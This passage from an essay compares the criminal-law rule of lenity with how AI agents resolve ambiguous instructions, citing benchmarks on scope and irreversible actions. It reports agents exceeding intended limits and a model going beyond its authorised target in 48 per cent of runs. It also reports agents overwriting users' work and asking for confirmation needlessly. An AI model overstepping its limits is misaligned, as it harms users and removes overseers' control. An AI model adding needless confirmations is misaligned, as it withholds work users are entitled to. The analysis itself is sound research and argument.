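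More recent models have a related problem with unclear restrictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four different harnesses, which are the programs that run a model and give it tools. When the limits on what the agents could do were ambiguous, they completed 72.3 per cent of the tasks but kept within the intended limits in only 46.6 per cent of runs. With clear limits, they did so in 98.7 per cent. The researchers estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate on these tasks by only about three percentage points. (When the researchers left the limits out completely, no run succeeded, but they were scoring the agents on restrictions nobody had mentioned.)

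Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in a test set. Across clear and vague instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95 per cent of cases.

Agents can also fail by asking too often. The scoring guide in *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing information, penalizes agents for repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, or asking many questions for little improvement. Users may also approve requests without reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests, though perhaps nearly all of those requests were fine.

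If nobody is available to answer, the agent may find a compromise. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, argues that courts should resolve unclear statutes to minimise expected dissatisfaction with the result. This can favour a moderate reading even when a more extreme one is more likely to be what the legislature wanted. An agent has more room to compromise than a court. It could move the old files to a folder that empties automatically after 30 days and tell the manager when that will happen, so that a mistake would be easy to fix whichever reading is right.

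### Whether a high threshold makes an agent useless

An agent that needs 98 per cent confidence before it acts will sometimes fail to do what its user wanted. The shared-drive table shows that this matters little when deletion is permanent, since even an agent that never deletes anything causes only slightly more trouble than one with the ideal threshold. But if there is a recycle bin, the 98 per cent threshold causes more trouble than having no default at all. A developer who applied that threshold to every action would make the agent worse at most of its work.

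The obvious answer is to use the high threshold only for actions that are hard to undo. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent is typical, an agent that asked before each one would ask about twice in a task of 250 tool calls. Many users would tolerate that, and the agent could skip the question whenever the instruction clearly covered the action.

Individual uses vary a lot around that average, though. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so a customer service agent would have to ask constantly. Anthropic also had Claude classify each tool call in isolation, but a series of steps can be irreversible even if each one looks harmless. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people often keep old versions of their work, so other work may involve more irreversible actions.

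A list of irreversible actions would leave out some dangerous actions that can be reversed. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14 to 38 per cent of runs on most kinds of task. The rate was 60 per cent for tasks that control how software is released and how traffic reaches it, and 77 per cent for tasks involving shared infrastructure. A change to a shared setting may be easy to reverse, but it can affect many people before anyone notices. The high threshold should cover these changes too.

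Some evidence suggests that caution need not greatly reduce how much work a model completes. OpenAI tested whether its models could complete difficult tasks without overwriting a user's existing work. It had previously relied on extra cautious prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them while working more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting in 83 per cent of cases, down from 88 per cent for GPT-5.5. Both models finished the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44 per cent of cases, so the less careful model did not get more work done properly. This is only weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

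OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they had permission to do. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while the next model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so this restraint did not require a weaker model. To argue that caution makes agents useless, one would need to show that GPT-6 Astra also gives up on tasks it should finish. OpenAI has a separate test for a failure of that kind, in which agents ask for confirmation when nothing in the task or the rules requires it.

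### What carries over from courts

Some features of statutory interpretation carry over well to AI. Many judges apply the same statute, and many copies of a model apply the same instructions, so inconsistent readings are a problem for both. Judges and models also have to apply words to situations their author did not foresee, and both have incentives to treat those words as clearer than they are. A judge's opinion is more convincing if the text seems to settle the case, while an agent's training usually rewards finished tasks, which, as Ji and colleagues point out, encourages it to act.

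The justifications for lenity apply less well to AI. Ha lists the three that courts usually give in the *Wake Forest Law Review Online*: fair notice to the defendant, the separation of powers, and a presumption in favour of liberty. Fair notice matters because the state may imprison someone who misjudged what the law allowed, but an AI agent doesn't face prison if it misreads an instruction. Its users do need to know what it will do, but that supports a predictable default, and lenity has not been very predictable.

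The presumption of liberty could seriously mislead an AI developer. In criminal law, the defendant is both the person the rule restricts and the person who suffers if a court reads it too broadly. With AI, the rule restricts the agent, but the people who suffer from a misreading are usually its users or strangers. A developer who copied lenity literally would tell the agent to read every restriction on itself narrowly, which is close to the permissive reading that OpenAI reported as a fault in GPT-5.6. To keep lenity's purpose, the developer should have the agent resolve doubts in favour of the people its actions could harm.

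The separation of powers has only a loose counterpart in AI. Courts leave the definition of crimes to the legislature partly because voters elect it. That constitutional reason doesn't apply to an office assistant, but the manager still has the authority to decide what happens to the files, and an agent that guesses that an instruction is broad takes some of that decision away from the manager.

Another difference is that a judge learns of competing readings from the lawyers on each side, while an agent normally has nobody arguing for the other reading. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds that agents work with less human oversight, which leaves more room for misreading. A developer could have a second model look for another plausible reading before the agent takes any permanent action. This would do some of the opposing lawyer's job, although two similar models might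 miss the same meaning.

Courts can also correct and build on each other's work. He et al. note that higher courts review lower courts' interpretations of the law, judges follow earlier decisions, and legislatures leave records of what they intended. Methods for training models on written principles have no real equivalent. This makes a vague rule riskier for an AI system than for a court, because fewer people can catch a bad reading before the model repeats it for thousands of users.

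Unlike courts, an agent can usually get a quick answer from the author of its instructions. *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) starts from the puzzle that many canons go against what the legislature probably wanted. One reason to keep such a canon is that it can push the legislature to say what it means, as *Santos* pushed Congress to define "proceeds" almost a year later. If an agent archives the old files and says so, the manager can reply "no, delete them" within a minute.
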